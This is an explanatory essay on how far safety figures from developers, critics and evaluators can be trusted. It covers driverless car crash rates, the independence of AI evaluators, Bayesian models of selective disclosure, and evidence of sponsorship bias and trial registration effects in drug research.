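# When AI developers and their critics both have a stake, whose safety numbers can be trusted?

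## What is a safety number, and who has a stake in it?

A safety number is a published figure for how often a product causes harm, how well it avoids harm, or how likely a harm is. Drug companies publish the share of patients who had a side effect, driverless car operators publish crashes per million miles, and artificial intelligence (AI) developers publish the share of dangerous requests that a chatbot refused. Regulators use these numbers to license products, and insurers use them to set prices. Few people who rely on a safety number could have produced it themselves, so in practice they choose which source to believe.

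Many of those sources would gain money, reputation or support for their cause if the number came out one way. These are motivated sources, and they include campaign groups as well as companies. A motivated source can still be honest. An outside analyst is anyone who produces or checks a safety number without belonging to the developer or to a group campaigning against that developer. Outside analysts also have stakes, though usually less obvious ones.

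### Four choices inside one figure

*RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024), which came out of a working group of developers, insurers and academics, describes the usual way traffic researchers measure safety. They divide the number of crashes of a given severity by exposure, meaning the amount of use over which the crashes occurred, such as miles driven. A safety claim compares that rate with a benchmark, which is the rate of harm in a comparison group. The same method applies to drugs and chatbots, where exposure might be patients treated or conversations held. In each case, someone has to decide which harms to count, how severe they must be, how to measure exposure and which benchmark to use.

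Each choice can reverse a result. Suppose a company runs driverless shuttles in a town for a year. They drive 2 million miles and have 40 collisions. Most are scrapes, but 2 injure someone. Police records for human drivers in the same town show 10 crashes per million miles, 2 of them with injuries. Two analysts, Ada and Ben, receive all of this data. Ada counts every collision and reports that the shuttles crash twice as often as human drivers. Ben thinks scrapes are unimportant, so he counts only collisions with injuries and reports that the shuttles are half as dangerous. Neither has made an arithmetic error or hidden anything.

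| Method | Shuttles, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada: every collision | 20 | 10 | Twice as many crashes |
| Ben: injury crashes only | 1 | 2 | Half as many injury crashes |
| Ada, adding human crashes that police never heard of | 20 | over 20 | No more crashes than people |
| Ben, over miles with somebody aboard | 2 | 2 | No difference |
| Ben, adding three passengers hurt by hard braking | 2.5 | 2 | A quarter more injuries |

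The lower rows change one choice at a time. Ada's comparison rate is too low because it includes only human crashes reported to the police, while her shuttle count includes every scrape. Scanlon and colleagues cite national estimates for the United States in which drivers report fewer than half of their crashes to the police, and about a third of injury crashes go unreported. If the shuttles drive half their miles empty, and both injury crashes happened with passengers aboard, the shuttles' advantage in Ben's figures disappears once he counts only occupied miles. The last row adds a harm that both analysts left out, passengers thrown about when a shuttle braked without hitting anything. That row is unfair to the shuttles, though, because nobody records the same falls in human-driven cars.

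Ben also has data on only two injury crashes. A third would have changed "half" to "three quarters", which is why Scanlon and colleagues ask researchers to publish the uncertainty along with the estimate. They also warn against applying results from minor crashes to severe ones, whose causes may differ, so Ben can't yet conclude anything about deaths.

Honest analysts do disagree this widely in real research. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (2022), Breznau, Rinke and colleagues gave 73 research teams identical survey data and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams' answers ranged from a large negative effect to a large positive one. Breznau and colleagues had tracked every step of the teams' work, yet the teams' choices in designing their tests explained very little of the spread. Crash statistics probably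 leave analysts less room to disagree, because a collision is easier to measure precisely than support for social policy. Still, a difference between two safety numbers is weak evidence that either author cheated.

### The producers and what they gain

Developers have the most obvious stake, because a good safety number helps sell their product and a bad one may lose them a licence. They also tend to hold the exposure data, such as miles driven, which gives them influence their critics lack. Jang (2026) points out in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (ADS stands for automated driving system) that only a few operators of driverless cars publish the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. According to *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023), researchers have to rely on whatever rates manufacturers volunteer when governments and independent bodies have no figures.

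Campaign groups want a law, a recall or a ban, and an alarming figure helps them win the argument and raise money. Litigants want to win damages or avoid paying them, though a lawsuit can also reveal internal documents that would otherwise have stayed private. Journalists gain readers from a striking number, whether it is alarming or reassuring. Academics need publications and grants, and surprising results are easier to publish.

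Regulators and insurers are more neutral than these, but only up to a point. An agency has a reason to keep believing a product is safe if it licensed it, and a reason to find hazards if it wants more staff and powers. An insurer loses money on claims if it underestimates crashes and loses customers to a cheaper rival if it overestimates them, so accurate estimates mostly serve its commercial interest. But it would also profit from almost anything that reduced claims, including safety rules that other people have to pay for.

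Evaluators, the organisations that test AI models or review developers' claims about them, are the newest producers of safety numbers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a small field of specialised private bodies, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, alongside a few government ones, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Most evaluators need something from the companies they check. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) says that outside evaluations typically happen when a developer opts in or pays, and that the developer controls the terms in both cases. It adds that the pool of qualified people is small and shares social circles and opinions about risk with developers' staff. Kalkar and colleagues also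 have a conflict of interest, because they work at evaluation bodies and their proposals would bring such bodies secure funding and more work, though this does not make their criticism wrong.

### Stakes other than money

In *Disclosure of Financial and Non-Financial Relationships and Activities, and Conflicts of Interest*, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) says a potential conflict of interest exists whenever a secondary interest, such as financial gain, may influence professional judgement about a primary one, such as patients' welfare. The committee lists money first because it is the easiest interest to identify, but also includes personal relationships, rivalries, academic competition and intellectual beliefs.

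A researcher who depends on access to a company's systems also has a stake, because some findings might end that access. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) note in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that this pressure can work without open censorship. Similarly, an analyst who hopes to be hired by a developer, or who built a reputation on warning against it, has a stake because some findings could hurt their career.

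Conviction is the hardest stake to observe, and one study that appeared to detect its influence depended on a coding error. In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) drew on the same many-teams experiment, this time with 158 researchers in 71 teams, who had stated their views on immigration policy before they began. They reported that teams that favoured immigration tended to find more favourable effects. In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) reproduced the numbers and found that the error had excluded four teams whose data contradicted the hypothesis. They then estimated 84 models. *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* (2026) reports that 81 of these showed no detectable effect of ideology, and that the other three were Borjas and Breznau's preferred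 model and two close variants of it. In this case, knowing analysts' politics did not allow anyone to predict their findings, but one data set on one topic cannot rule out that conviction affects results elsewhere, and it may well do so.

The ICMJE makes the same point about interests in general, that a tie does not always mean a problematic influence. A source with a stake can still be right. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's own results point the same way, so a reader who dismissed them because of their source would have lost good information.

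### Four kinds of independence

An analyst can be independent of the party under scrutiny in at least four ways, though people often call an analyst "independent" after checking only who paid. Independence of funding means that the party does not pay the analyst. Independence of data means that the analyst can get the underlying records without relying on the party to select or supply them. Independence of analysis means that the analyst chooses the question and the method and interprets the results. Independence of publication means that the party cannot delay, edit or block the result.

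Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, paid for a large study of both platforms during the 2020 US election, but the outside academics accepted no money from the company. Joshua Tucker, who co-chaired the academic group, told the journalist Kurt Wagner (2020) that this was "crucial to our independence". When the first papers appeared, Meta credited the academics with "full operational and intellectual independence" in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023).

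The project also had an official observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin, who sat through more than 500 hours of meetings. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, he judged the work rigorous and trustworthy but described its independence as "independence by permission". The academics had the final say over research design and interpretation, but they did not have the raw data on individual users. They could check code and watch Meta's researchers run an analysis on a shared screen. Meta could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds. One team asked for data on who follows whom and was refused, then learned after a journal had accepted its paper that Meta could have supplied some kind of network data. Wagner could not tell whether that was concealment or a misunderstanding. Former employees had told him that Meta's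 researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything.

The missing data may have mattered a good deal. One of the papers compared Facebook's ordinary feed, which an algorithm sorts, with a feed in reverse chronological order. Untrustworthy content made up a 40.9% smaller share of the ordinary feed than of the chronological one, which suggested that the algorithm protected users against misinformation. But Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that during the experiment Meta had made 63 emergency changes to the ordinary feed, meant to push down untrustworthy news after the election, which the original paper did not report. In a separate data set, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% over a period that overlapped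 with the experiment. The two percentages can't simply be subtracted, because the periods do not match exactly and the two teams measured untrustworthiness differently, but a considerable part of the apparent benefit could have come from temporary measures.

Meta told the editor of *Science*, which had published the paper, that it had been forthcoming about the changes. Michael Wagner told the editor that Facebook had announced them publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely. Courthouse News reported both replies. Whichever account is right, taking no money from Meta did not protect the academics from this problem. They had registered their design in advance, but Meta had no duty to register changes to the product under study. Bagchi and colleagues used data from Meta for their check, drawn from a collection that the company has not updated since 2022.

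Other analysts depend on companies in different ways. Jang could study driverless crashes without any company's permission because the US government publishes the incident reports, but the operators write those reports. When Jang had a language model read the narratives, it identified the driverless car as the striking vehicle in only 7 of the 26 crashes where the recorded points of contact showed that it was. Jang therefore relied on the contact records for that question. Adan and colleagues describe Uhura, a benchmark for African languages designed by the African research community Masakhane. Its designers chose the tests, but they ran them on OpenAI and Anthropic models through the companies' commercial services, partly with free credits from OpenAI. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to place evaluators inside their companies with privileges like those of employees, but Kalkar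 and colleagues already report tensions over what these evaluators may publish.

Medical editors deal with the four separately. The ICMJE asks authors to name their funders, state the funders' role in the design, analysis and writing, and refuse any contract that interferes with their access to the data or freedom to publish. In a January revision, the ICMJE (2026) added that when academics work with a non-academic partner, at least one academic author should have accessed the primary data and be able to take part in the analysis. By Michael Wagner's account, the Meta project would not have met that rule, although its academics were stricter about money than many medical researchers are.

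### Judging a source by its record

Independence is a reason to expect good numbers from a source, but a record of producing them is better evidence. A source earns trust when later evidence repeatedly confirms its numbers, including those unwelcome to its funders.

The condition about unwelcome numbers matters most, because a reassuring figure is informative only if its publisher is less likely to give one when the product is dangerous. Suppose a trade body publishes a reassuring figure 95 times in 100 when a product is safe and 90 times in 100 when it is dangerous. A reader who starts at even odds should then put the chance that the product is safe at 95/(95 + 90), or about 51%, so the figure has barely changed the reader's estimate. If a laboratory reassures 90 times in 100 when a product is safe but only 20 times in 100 when it is dangerous, its reassurance takes the same reader to 90/(90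 + 20), or about 82%. In a market where most products are safe, both bodies will usually be right, so the difference between them will show in how they report on dangerous products and barely at all in a count of correct figures.

The same test applies to critics. A campaign group builds a track record when its warnings prove correct, and a better one if it has also published a finding that a hazard was smaller than its supporters believed. The confirmation has to come from data the source did not control, since a company that repeats its own study on its own records has confirmed very little.

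Some sources have no track record to inspect, because most AI evaluators are new and estimates about a catastrophe that has never happened can't be checked against later evidence. Readers then have to rely on the four kinds of independence and the soundness of the method, which are weaker grounds for trust than a track record. Even a long record deserves some suspicion, because outsiders see only the figures a source chose to release, and a source that hides its mistakes will look more accurate than it is.

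## What can a reader learn when each side picks its evidence?

When a developer publishes one test result and a campaign group publishes another, both can be true. How much either result should change a reader's mind depends on how each side chose what to publish, and readers usually know little about that choice.

The standard measure of a report's weight is its likelihood ratio, the probability that the report would appear if the product were safe divided by the probability that it would appear if the product were unsafe. Readers multiply their starting odds that the product is safe by this ratio. For someone at even odds, a ratio of 4 gives odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance that the product is safe. A ratio of 1/4 gives a 20% chance, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. The economist Paul Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved that ranking reports by this ratio does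 not depend on the reader's starting opinion, so an optimist and a pessimist should agree on which of two reports is better news even though they will reach different estimates.

### Ten tests and two headlines

Suppose a safe system passes each test with probability 0.8, an unsafe system passes with probability 0.2, and the results are independent. If a company announces a single test in advance, runs it and reports a pass, that result is 0.8/0.2 = 4 times as likely if the system is safe as if it is unsafe.

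Now suppose the company runs five tests in private and publishes a single pass if it gets any. A safe system fails all five with probability 0.2⁵, or 0.0003, and an unsafe system does so with probability 0.8⁵, or 0.3277. The company will therefore have a pass to publish with probability 0.9997 if the system is safe and 0.6723 if it is unsafe. The ratio falls to 0.9997/0.6723, about 1.5, so a reader who started at even odds should raise the probability that the system is safe to only 60%.

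| Tests run in private | Chance of at least one pass, safe system | Chance of at least one pass, unsafe system | Likelihood ratio of the published pass | Even odds become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 4 | 80% |
| 2 | 96% | 36% | 2.7 | 73% |
| 5 | 99.97% | 67% | 1.5 | 60% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 89% | 1.1 | 53% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 99% | 1.01 | 50% |

The company could print the same true sentence, "the system passed the test", in every row.

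A critic then runs five other tests and publishes a fail if there is one. The critic will have a fail to publish with probability 0.6723 if the system is safe and 0.9997 if it is unsafe, a ratio of about 0.67. Multiplying this by the developer's ratio gives exactly 1. Readers will see a pass from the developer and a fail from the critic about two times in three whether the system is safe or not, so they learn nothing about its safety from seeing both.

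The two camps had almost certainly done enough testing to answer the question, but each published only one of the ten results. Each pass multiplies the odds that the system is safe by 4 and each fail divides them by 4, so the full record multiplies them by 4 to the power of passes minus fails. A safe system would typically pass eight tests and fail two, which gives 4⁶, or 4,096. Even six passes and four fails would give 16, enough to take a reader from even odds to a 94% probability that the system is safe. Only a five–five tie would leave the reader's estimate unchanged, and that happens less than 3% of the time.

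In practice, nobody knows the pass rates of safe and unsafe systems so precisely, and ten near-copies of one test provide little more evidence than one. Both problems weaken the full record, but neither makes the two headlines more informative.

### Why the midpoint is not a compromise

When two reports cancel out, a reader should rely on whatever else they know rather than move to the middle. A reader who had good reason to start at 90%, perhaps from the record of similar products, should stay at 90% after seeing both headlines. A reader who started at 50% also stays there, which looks like a compromise between the camps but is just their starting estimate.

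The midpoint between two published figures depends on whether the risk is expressed as harms per use or uses per harm. Suppose a developer puts the risk of serious harm at 1 per million uses and a campaign group puts it at 100 per million. The average is 50.5 per million. The same claims can be stated as one harm in 1,000,000 uses and one in 10,000, and averaging those gives one in 505,000, or about 2 per million. The evidence doesn't favour either midpoint, though they differ by a factor of about 25. Taking the midpoint also rewards exaggeration, because the campaign group could triple its figure and raise the first midpoint to 150.5 per million without any new evidence.

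*Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (Cao and Sun, 2026) shows how far averaging can go wrong even when every item is genuine. In its example, one observation in five has the value 9 and the rest have the value 4, so the true average is 5. The values have no units, but they could be injuries per million journeys. One camp wants a high estimate and shows only 9s, while the other wants a low one and shows only 4s. A reader who sees equal numbers of each and averages them gets 6.5. If the 9s were so rare that the true average was 4.05, the reader would still get 6.5, because the result depends on how extreme the selected findings are, not on how common they are.

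Cao and Sun also describe a rule under which averaging works. A panel lists every study before the results exist, as drug trial registers do, and gives each a fixed weight. Owners may still withhold a study, but they can't transfer its weight to another. If the camps have equal total weight, the first publishes the fifth of its studies that found 9 and the second publishes the four fifths that found 4, so the published values appear in their true proportions and average 5. This holds for large collections of studies when both camps draw on the same kind of evidence, though the estimate is less precise than if every study were published. Without such a rule, averaging makes sense when sources measure the same thing, make independent random errors and publish whatever they find, but opposed camps usually publish selectively.

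### What silence reveals

If readers know that a company ran five tests and would have published any pass, they can infer from its silence that all five failed. The likelihood ratio is 1/1,024, the same as if the company had published five fails.

In Milgrom's "persuasion game", this reasoning leads the seller to reveal everything. A salesman holds several facts about a product and may report or conceal each one, but he cannot lie. The buyer knows that he wants a sale. Imagine ten companies whose products score from 1 to 10 on a safety test. If nobody publishes, buyers assume that each product has the average score, 5.5, so the companies with scores of 6 and above publish. The average among the silent companies is now 3, so those with 4 and 5 publish too. That lowers the average again, and this process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the company with a score of 1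 stays silent and buyers can infer its score.

Milgrom's own proof is shorter. The salesman could always disclose everything, so he will choose a vaguer report only if it leaves the buyer with at least as good an opinion of the product. The buyer therefore never underrates a product. If she understands the salesman's strategy, she is also right on average, so she can't overrate any product either. A vague report thus can't give her a better opinion of a product than full disclosure would.

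This kind of scepticism has a severe effect in the five-test example. The ratio of 1.5 holds only if the company would publish one pass however many it had. If it was free to publish more, and the reader knows that it ran five tests, then a single pass looks bad, because a company with two passes would have shown both. A sceptical reader counts the four missing results as fails, which makes the ratio 4^(1 − 4), or 1/64.

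Such a reader has to know that there were five tests. Milgrom explicitly assumes that the buyer can check statements like "I have reported everything I know", and he leaves the case of an unknown number of facts for others. If there is an even chance that the company ran no tests, the ratio for its silence rises from 1/1,024 to about 0.75, and a reader who starts at even odds moves only to 43%. The reader can't tell a company that failed all five tests from one that never tested.

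*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a source that announces one test, reports the result, and may then run more tests in private. They find that possible hidden tests damage the source's credibility only if the audience is unsure how many it could have run. When the audience knows the maximum, the source can show it has hidden nothing by running that many tests, even pointless ones, and publishing all the results.

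A regulator should also worry most about hidden tests when the published evidence is middling. Dai and colleagues give an example that can be read as a regulator's decision. The regulator bans a product if the chance that it is good is below one third, approves it fully above two thirds, and restricts it in between. If a company's announced test leaves the regulator's estimate at one half, the company has a motive to test again in private and publish only good news, since this might win full approval and cannot make things worse. If the estimate is three quarters, the company already has full approval and gains nothing from more tests.

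Readers may also be too trusting for unravelling to begin. Cao and Sun cite experiments in which people did not allow enough for missing information.

### Results that hurt their publisher

A failed safety test is stronger evidence when the company publishes it than when a critic does. Suppose a safe model is four times as likely as an unsafe one to pass a test, and a quarter as likely to fail it. Suppose also that half of all companies run one test and publish the result whatever it is, while the other half run five and publish only a pass. A reader who can't tell them apart should give a published pass a likelihood ratio of about 2.1 instead of 4, because the company may have picked it. A published fail keeps its full ratio of 1/4, because only a company that publishes whatever it finds would publish a fail. If critics divide in the same way, with half running five tests and publishing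 only a fail, a critic's fail has a ratio of about 0.48, while a critic's pass keeps the full ratio of 4. A reader who starts at even odds that the model is safe should therefore drop to 20% if the company reports a fail and to 33% if a critic does.

An admission that seems to go against a source's interest is good evidence only if the reader has identified that interest correctly. A company may be happy to publicise the faults of an old model when it has a new one to sell, and a campaign group may concede a small point to make a larger accusation more believable. The source must also have chosen to publish the admission. If a court forces a company to hand over its files and an opponent's lawyers pick out the worst page, the opponent has selected that evidence, even though the company wrote it.

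A source that publishes some bad results may still be hiding others. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) finds that the best strategy for a source with hidden data is roughly to make an inflated claim and then publish a large amount of evidence that looks the way it would if the claim were true. If a safe system typically passes eight tests in ten and an unsafe one passes two in ten, the unsafe system's developer could test it 40 times and publish the eight or so passes with two of the failures. That record would look the same as a typical one from a safe system tested ten times. One defence is to use tests that unsafe systems almost never pass. If an unsafe system passed only one time in a hundred, its developer would need about 800 attempts to collect eight passes.

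### When an opponent fills the gaps

Readers who lack the knowledge or patience for this kind of scepticism might hope that an opponent will supply whatever a source leaves out. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) finds that a sophisticated decision maker who is well informed about the subject and the parties' motives may not need such competition. For a naive or poorly informed decision maker, competition is not generally enough, but it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) summarises the condition: whatever the truth is, at least one party must want it known. That party also needs evidence that the audience can check.

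Readers can learn much more when both sides have access to the same facts, even if neither side becomes more honest. In the ten-test example, each camp held five results that the other could not see. If both had held all ten, the company would have published every pass and the critic every fail, and even a naive reader could have counted them.

Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that competition is guaranteed not to reduce what the audience learns, whatever the parties want, only if each party could produce alone any evidence that all of them could produce together. In practice, developers hold most of the records, and even official evaluators face limits on what they may see. The proof also assumes that evidence costs nothing, that the parties act at the same time and that everyone sees the results.

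In their example of what can otherwise go wrong, two drug companies can each reveal facts only about their own drug. Each drug works well for a given patient with probability 0.2. Half the patients buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work well for them. If neither company reveals anything, each sells to 25% of patients. If one reveals how well its drug works for each patient, its share falls to 20% and its rival's rises to 40%. If both reveal, each gets 34%. Both would gain by revealing together, but each does better by revealing nothing whatever the other does, so patients learn nothing. If each company could publish results about the other's drug, full disclosure would be an equilibrium. Rivalry between two sellers is therefore a poor substitute for a critic who can test the seller's product.

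The conclusion is more hopeful when direct opponents run their tests in public. In *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, Ravindran and Cui (2020) consider parties with exactly opposed interests who can each run independent experiments. When there are only two possibilities, such as safe and unsafe, the audience learns the truth in every equilibrium as long as at least one party cares what the audience believes. The camps in the ten-test example were just as opposed, but they could hide their results.

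Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) show in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that an extra source can leave the audience worse off when checkable evidence is expensive to disclose. Each source may disclose less because it expects others to disclose more. Gentzkow and Kamenica add that opponents who take turns may all keep quiet, each fearing what the others would reveal in reply.

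None of this helps with claims that nobody can check, because Milgrom's model assumes that a salesman can hide a fact but can't invent one. If a company can announce that its system passed a test regardless of the result, it will do so for safe and unsafe systems alike. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the announcement is no evidence of safety. Forecasts of a catastrophe that has never occurred have the same problem. An opponent can publish a different forecast, but there is no withheld result to reveal.

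### The case for paying advocates

Forcing companies to publish every result could lead them to run fewer tests. Tests cost money, and on average a fair test cannot improve a sensible reader's opinion of a product. A reader who starts at 50% is equally likely to end at 80% or 20% after the single announced test, and those average to 50%. A company that must publish everything therefore has little reason to pay for tests unless a sale or a licence depends on passing some threshold.

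Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, study how to get people to look for evidence. An employer wants facts on both sides of a decision, cannot see how hard an investigator works, and can base pay only on the final decision. Suppose a single neutral investigator finds one good argument for approving a product and one for banning it. The two cancel, and the employer decides as if the investigator had found nothing. An investigator who has found the first argument therefore has little reason to look for the second, since finding it could lose them their reward. Two advocates, each paid if the decision goes their way, do not face this conflict. According to Gentzkow and Kamenica, the employer gets either more information or the same information for less pay. *Partisan Advocates* extends the analysis to contracts that pay for the information itself, and again finds that partisans cost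 less to hire than impartial experts.

This is a good argument for having people whose job is to find faults, and it explains why a biased critic can be more useful than a neutral reviewer with no reason to look for them. It is a weaker argument for believing what advocates publish. The employer in Dewatripont and Tirole's model hires both sides and sets their rewards, whereas the public hires neither the developer nor the campaign group, and the two sides' budgets may be very unequal. Suppose a company tests an unsafe system 250 times, its critic can afford only five tests, and each publishes only the results that help its case. If the company can expect about 50 passes and the critic about four fails, a reader who counts the published results would conclude that the system is safe.

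## What happened to drug evidence when sponsors and critics both had a stake?

Drug research is a good place to measure selective reporting because a regulator holds the full record. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all its mid- and late-stage trials, whether or not it publishes them. The FDA also sees each trial's plan before the trial starts, so it knows what the company set out to measure. Drug company fees pay for part of the agency's work, but researchers can still use its files to compare journal articles with what the FDA saw.

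### The regulator's files and the journals

Turner and colleagues (2008), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, found 74 trials of 12 antidepressants in the FDA's files, covering 12,564 patients, and searched the journals for each trial. The FDA had judged about half of the trials positive, meaning the drug clearly beat a placebo on the measure fixed in advance.

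| FDA's verdict | Trials | Journal article agreed | Journal article suggested success | No article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read every published article would have counted 48 successes in 51 trials, or 94%. The FDA's full record had 38 successes in 74 trials, or 51%. The articles made the drugs look 32% more effective overall than the FDA's data did, and the exaggeration ranged from 11% to 69% for individual drugs. The drugs still beat placebo in the full record, but by a smaller margin than in the articles. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had withheld the failed trials, journals had rejected them, or both.

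Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals published all 15 positive trials as positive. They accurately reported the disappointing results of 7 of the other 15 trials (47%), compared with 11% for the older drugs, and exaggerated the drugs' effect about half as much. None of the trials of the two newest drugs was hidden or disguised. The developers of vilazodone, by contrast, ran seven trials and published only the two that succeeded. A single article covered two failed trials of desvenlafaxine and reported a significant benefit because it departed from the original plan for handling patients who dropped out.

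Four drugs are a small sample, and the practice may not have ended. In *The FDA considered the key Auvelity trial negative* (2026), the physician Kevin Kennedy argues that a leading psychiatry journal presented a depression trial as a clear success when the FDA had judged it a failure. This is one critic's reading of one trial, but it relies on the same kind of file that Turner and colleagues used.

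### How much a sponsor changes the result

The FDA's files show that favourable results are more likely to be published than unfavourable ones, but they don't show whether companies are worse than other researchers. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) examined that question in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review for Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence. They pooled 75 papers that had compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded in other ways. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked. If 50 in 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 64 in 100 sponsored studies would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion, a figure still cited in *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline on planning trials.

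There was far less evidence on harms, with only four papers comparing how often sponsored and independent studies reported favourable results. Their data were consistent with sponsored studies doing so anywhere from a third less often to nearly three times as often as independent ones. Most of what researchers know about sponsorship therefore concerns claims that a drug works, and may not apply to claims that a drug is safe.

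*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compares trials of the same two treatments under different sponsors, because companies may simply pay to test better drugs. The drug company Wyeth, for example, sold the antidepressant Effexor and paid for 14 trials against its rival Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of them. It did better in one of the three other trials that compared the two drugs without Wyeth as sole funder.

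The method also works with placebo-controlled trials. In trials of paroxetine (sold as Paxil) that involved its maker, 47% of patients on the drug improved substantially, against 31% on placebo, a gap of 16 percentage points. In trials without the maker, the figures were 25% and 23%, a gap of 2 points. The gap was therefore 14 points larger when the maker was involved.

Oostrom studied 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. On average, a manufacturer's involvement added 0.17 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely results vary) to its drug's advantage over the other treatments in the trial. That was 49% of the average advantage, which was 0.35. Adjusting for how long the drug had been on the market reduced the effect slightly, to 0.14. The result came mainly from the antidepressant trials, and there were too few antipsychotic trials to show whether the effect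 holds for those drugs alone.

The sponsorship effect was 39% when Oostrom compared company trials with trials that no company had backed. It rose to 83% in comparisons between rival companies' trials, because each company's trials favoured its own product. Oostrom roughly estimates that if regulators and doctors properly discounted sponsored results, regulators would approve 10% fewer psychiatric drugs and doctors would write 8% to 18% fewer prescriptions for them. Some doctors may already discount such results, which would make the change smaller.

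### Where the bias enters

Invented data probably explain little of this. Lundh and colleagues found that sponsored studies were about as well designed as others on most standard checks, and better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. In *Phacking in Clinical Trials*, Adda, Decker and Ottaviani looked for signs of tampering in results reported to ClinicalTrials.gov, the American trial register. If researchers often pushed failed results past the threshold for statistical significance, suspiciously many results would fall just beyond it. Adda and colleagues found no such cluster overall, although late-stage trials by small companies did show a jump at the threshold.

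A company can make its drug look better without falsifying data by choosing what to test it against. Oostrom found that sponsors tended to pick weaker competitors. This bias is in addition to the 49%, which was measured with the competitor held constant. *Efficacy of Levetiracetam in Patients With Pediatric Epilepsy* (2026) reports a strong association between who funded a trial of levetiracetam and what the trial compared it with.

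The choice of patients matters too. Oostrom recounts a dispute over St John's wort, a herbal remedy that a 1996 review with no company sponsor had found effective for mild to moderately severe depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, later backed a trial that concluded the herb did not work for major depression. Critics replied that Pfizer's patients were seriously depressed, and that even the herb's keen advocates did not expect it to help such people. Both results could be right, because the studies tested the herb on different kinds of patients.

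Authors can choose which outcome to put first and how to describe it after they have seen the data, as they did in the 11 antidepressant articles that presented failures as successes. Lundh and colleagues found that conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies than in others, so a reader in a hurry would do better to read the results table than the summary.

The largest part of the sponsor effect seems to come from trials that are never published. Oostrom had data from 77 unpublished trials, and adding them reduced the effect by 20%. Many more must be missing, because only 23% of the 163 suitable antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010 had results in Oostrom's data. By Oostrom's back-of-the-envelope calculation, including all the missing trials would remove about 90% of the effect if they resemble the unpublished ones in the data. Differences in design that Oostrom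 could measure, such as dose, length and the patients' age, explained only about 4% of the effect, but the margin of error runs as high as 45%, so design could matter much more.

### What registration changed

If hidden results cause most of the bias, making researchers announce their trials should reduce it. Since 2005, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) has required researchers to register a trial before enrolling patients if they want to publish it in a member journal. Oostrom found that the sponsor effect shrank after 2005 and was smaller in registered trials than in unregistered ones.

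*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) reports a larger change. It covers 55 large trials of heart drugs and dietary supplements funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, an American public body. The main outcome showed a significant benefit in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) and 2 of the 25 published from 2000 onwards (8%). Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication, but none of the earlier ones.

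Kaplan and Irvin's best evidence that registration made the difference is that in 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment significantly improved a cardiovascular measure other than the declared main outcome. Investigators could have claimed success in nearly half of the trials if they had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards. The temptation to do so isn't limited to companies, since the public paid for most of this research, although 23 of the 25 later trials also had some company money or free drugs.

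Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that their study can't show that registration caused the fall. Their two groups of trials divide at the date registration began, so anything else that changed around 2000 could produce the same pattern. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left new treatments less room to help, and the institute had become more involved in running its trials. Kaplan and Irvin's list also shows that 18 of the 25 later trials began before 2000, the year ClinicalTrials.gov opened. Those investigators may have felt bound by the register when they reported their results, but it can't have influenced their original plans.

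It is also unclear which of Kaplan and Irvin's two percentages is unusual. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* (2024) covers 120 very large trials across medicine, of which 33, or about 28%, significantly favoured the treatment on the main outcome. That share is between the two. Registration probably accounts for some of the drop from 57% to 8%, but nobody can say how much.

In *Necessary but still unacknowledged lessons from pediatric fluoxetine trials*, Plöderl argues that the benefit of fluoxetine (Prozac) for depressed children has shrunk over successive trials until it is no longer clinically meaningful. The paper's possible explanations include registration and sponsorship, but also that patients in the early trials guessed which pill they were taking.

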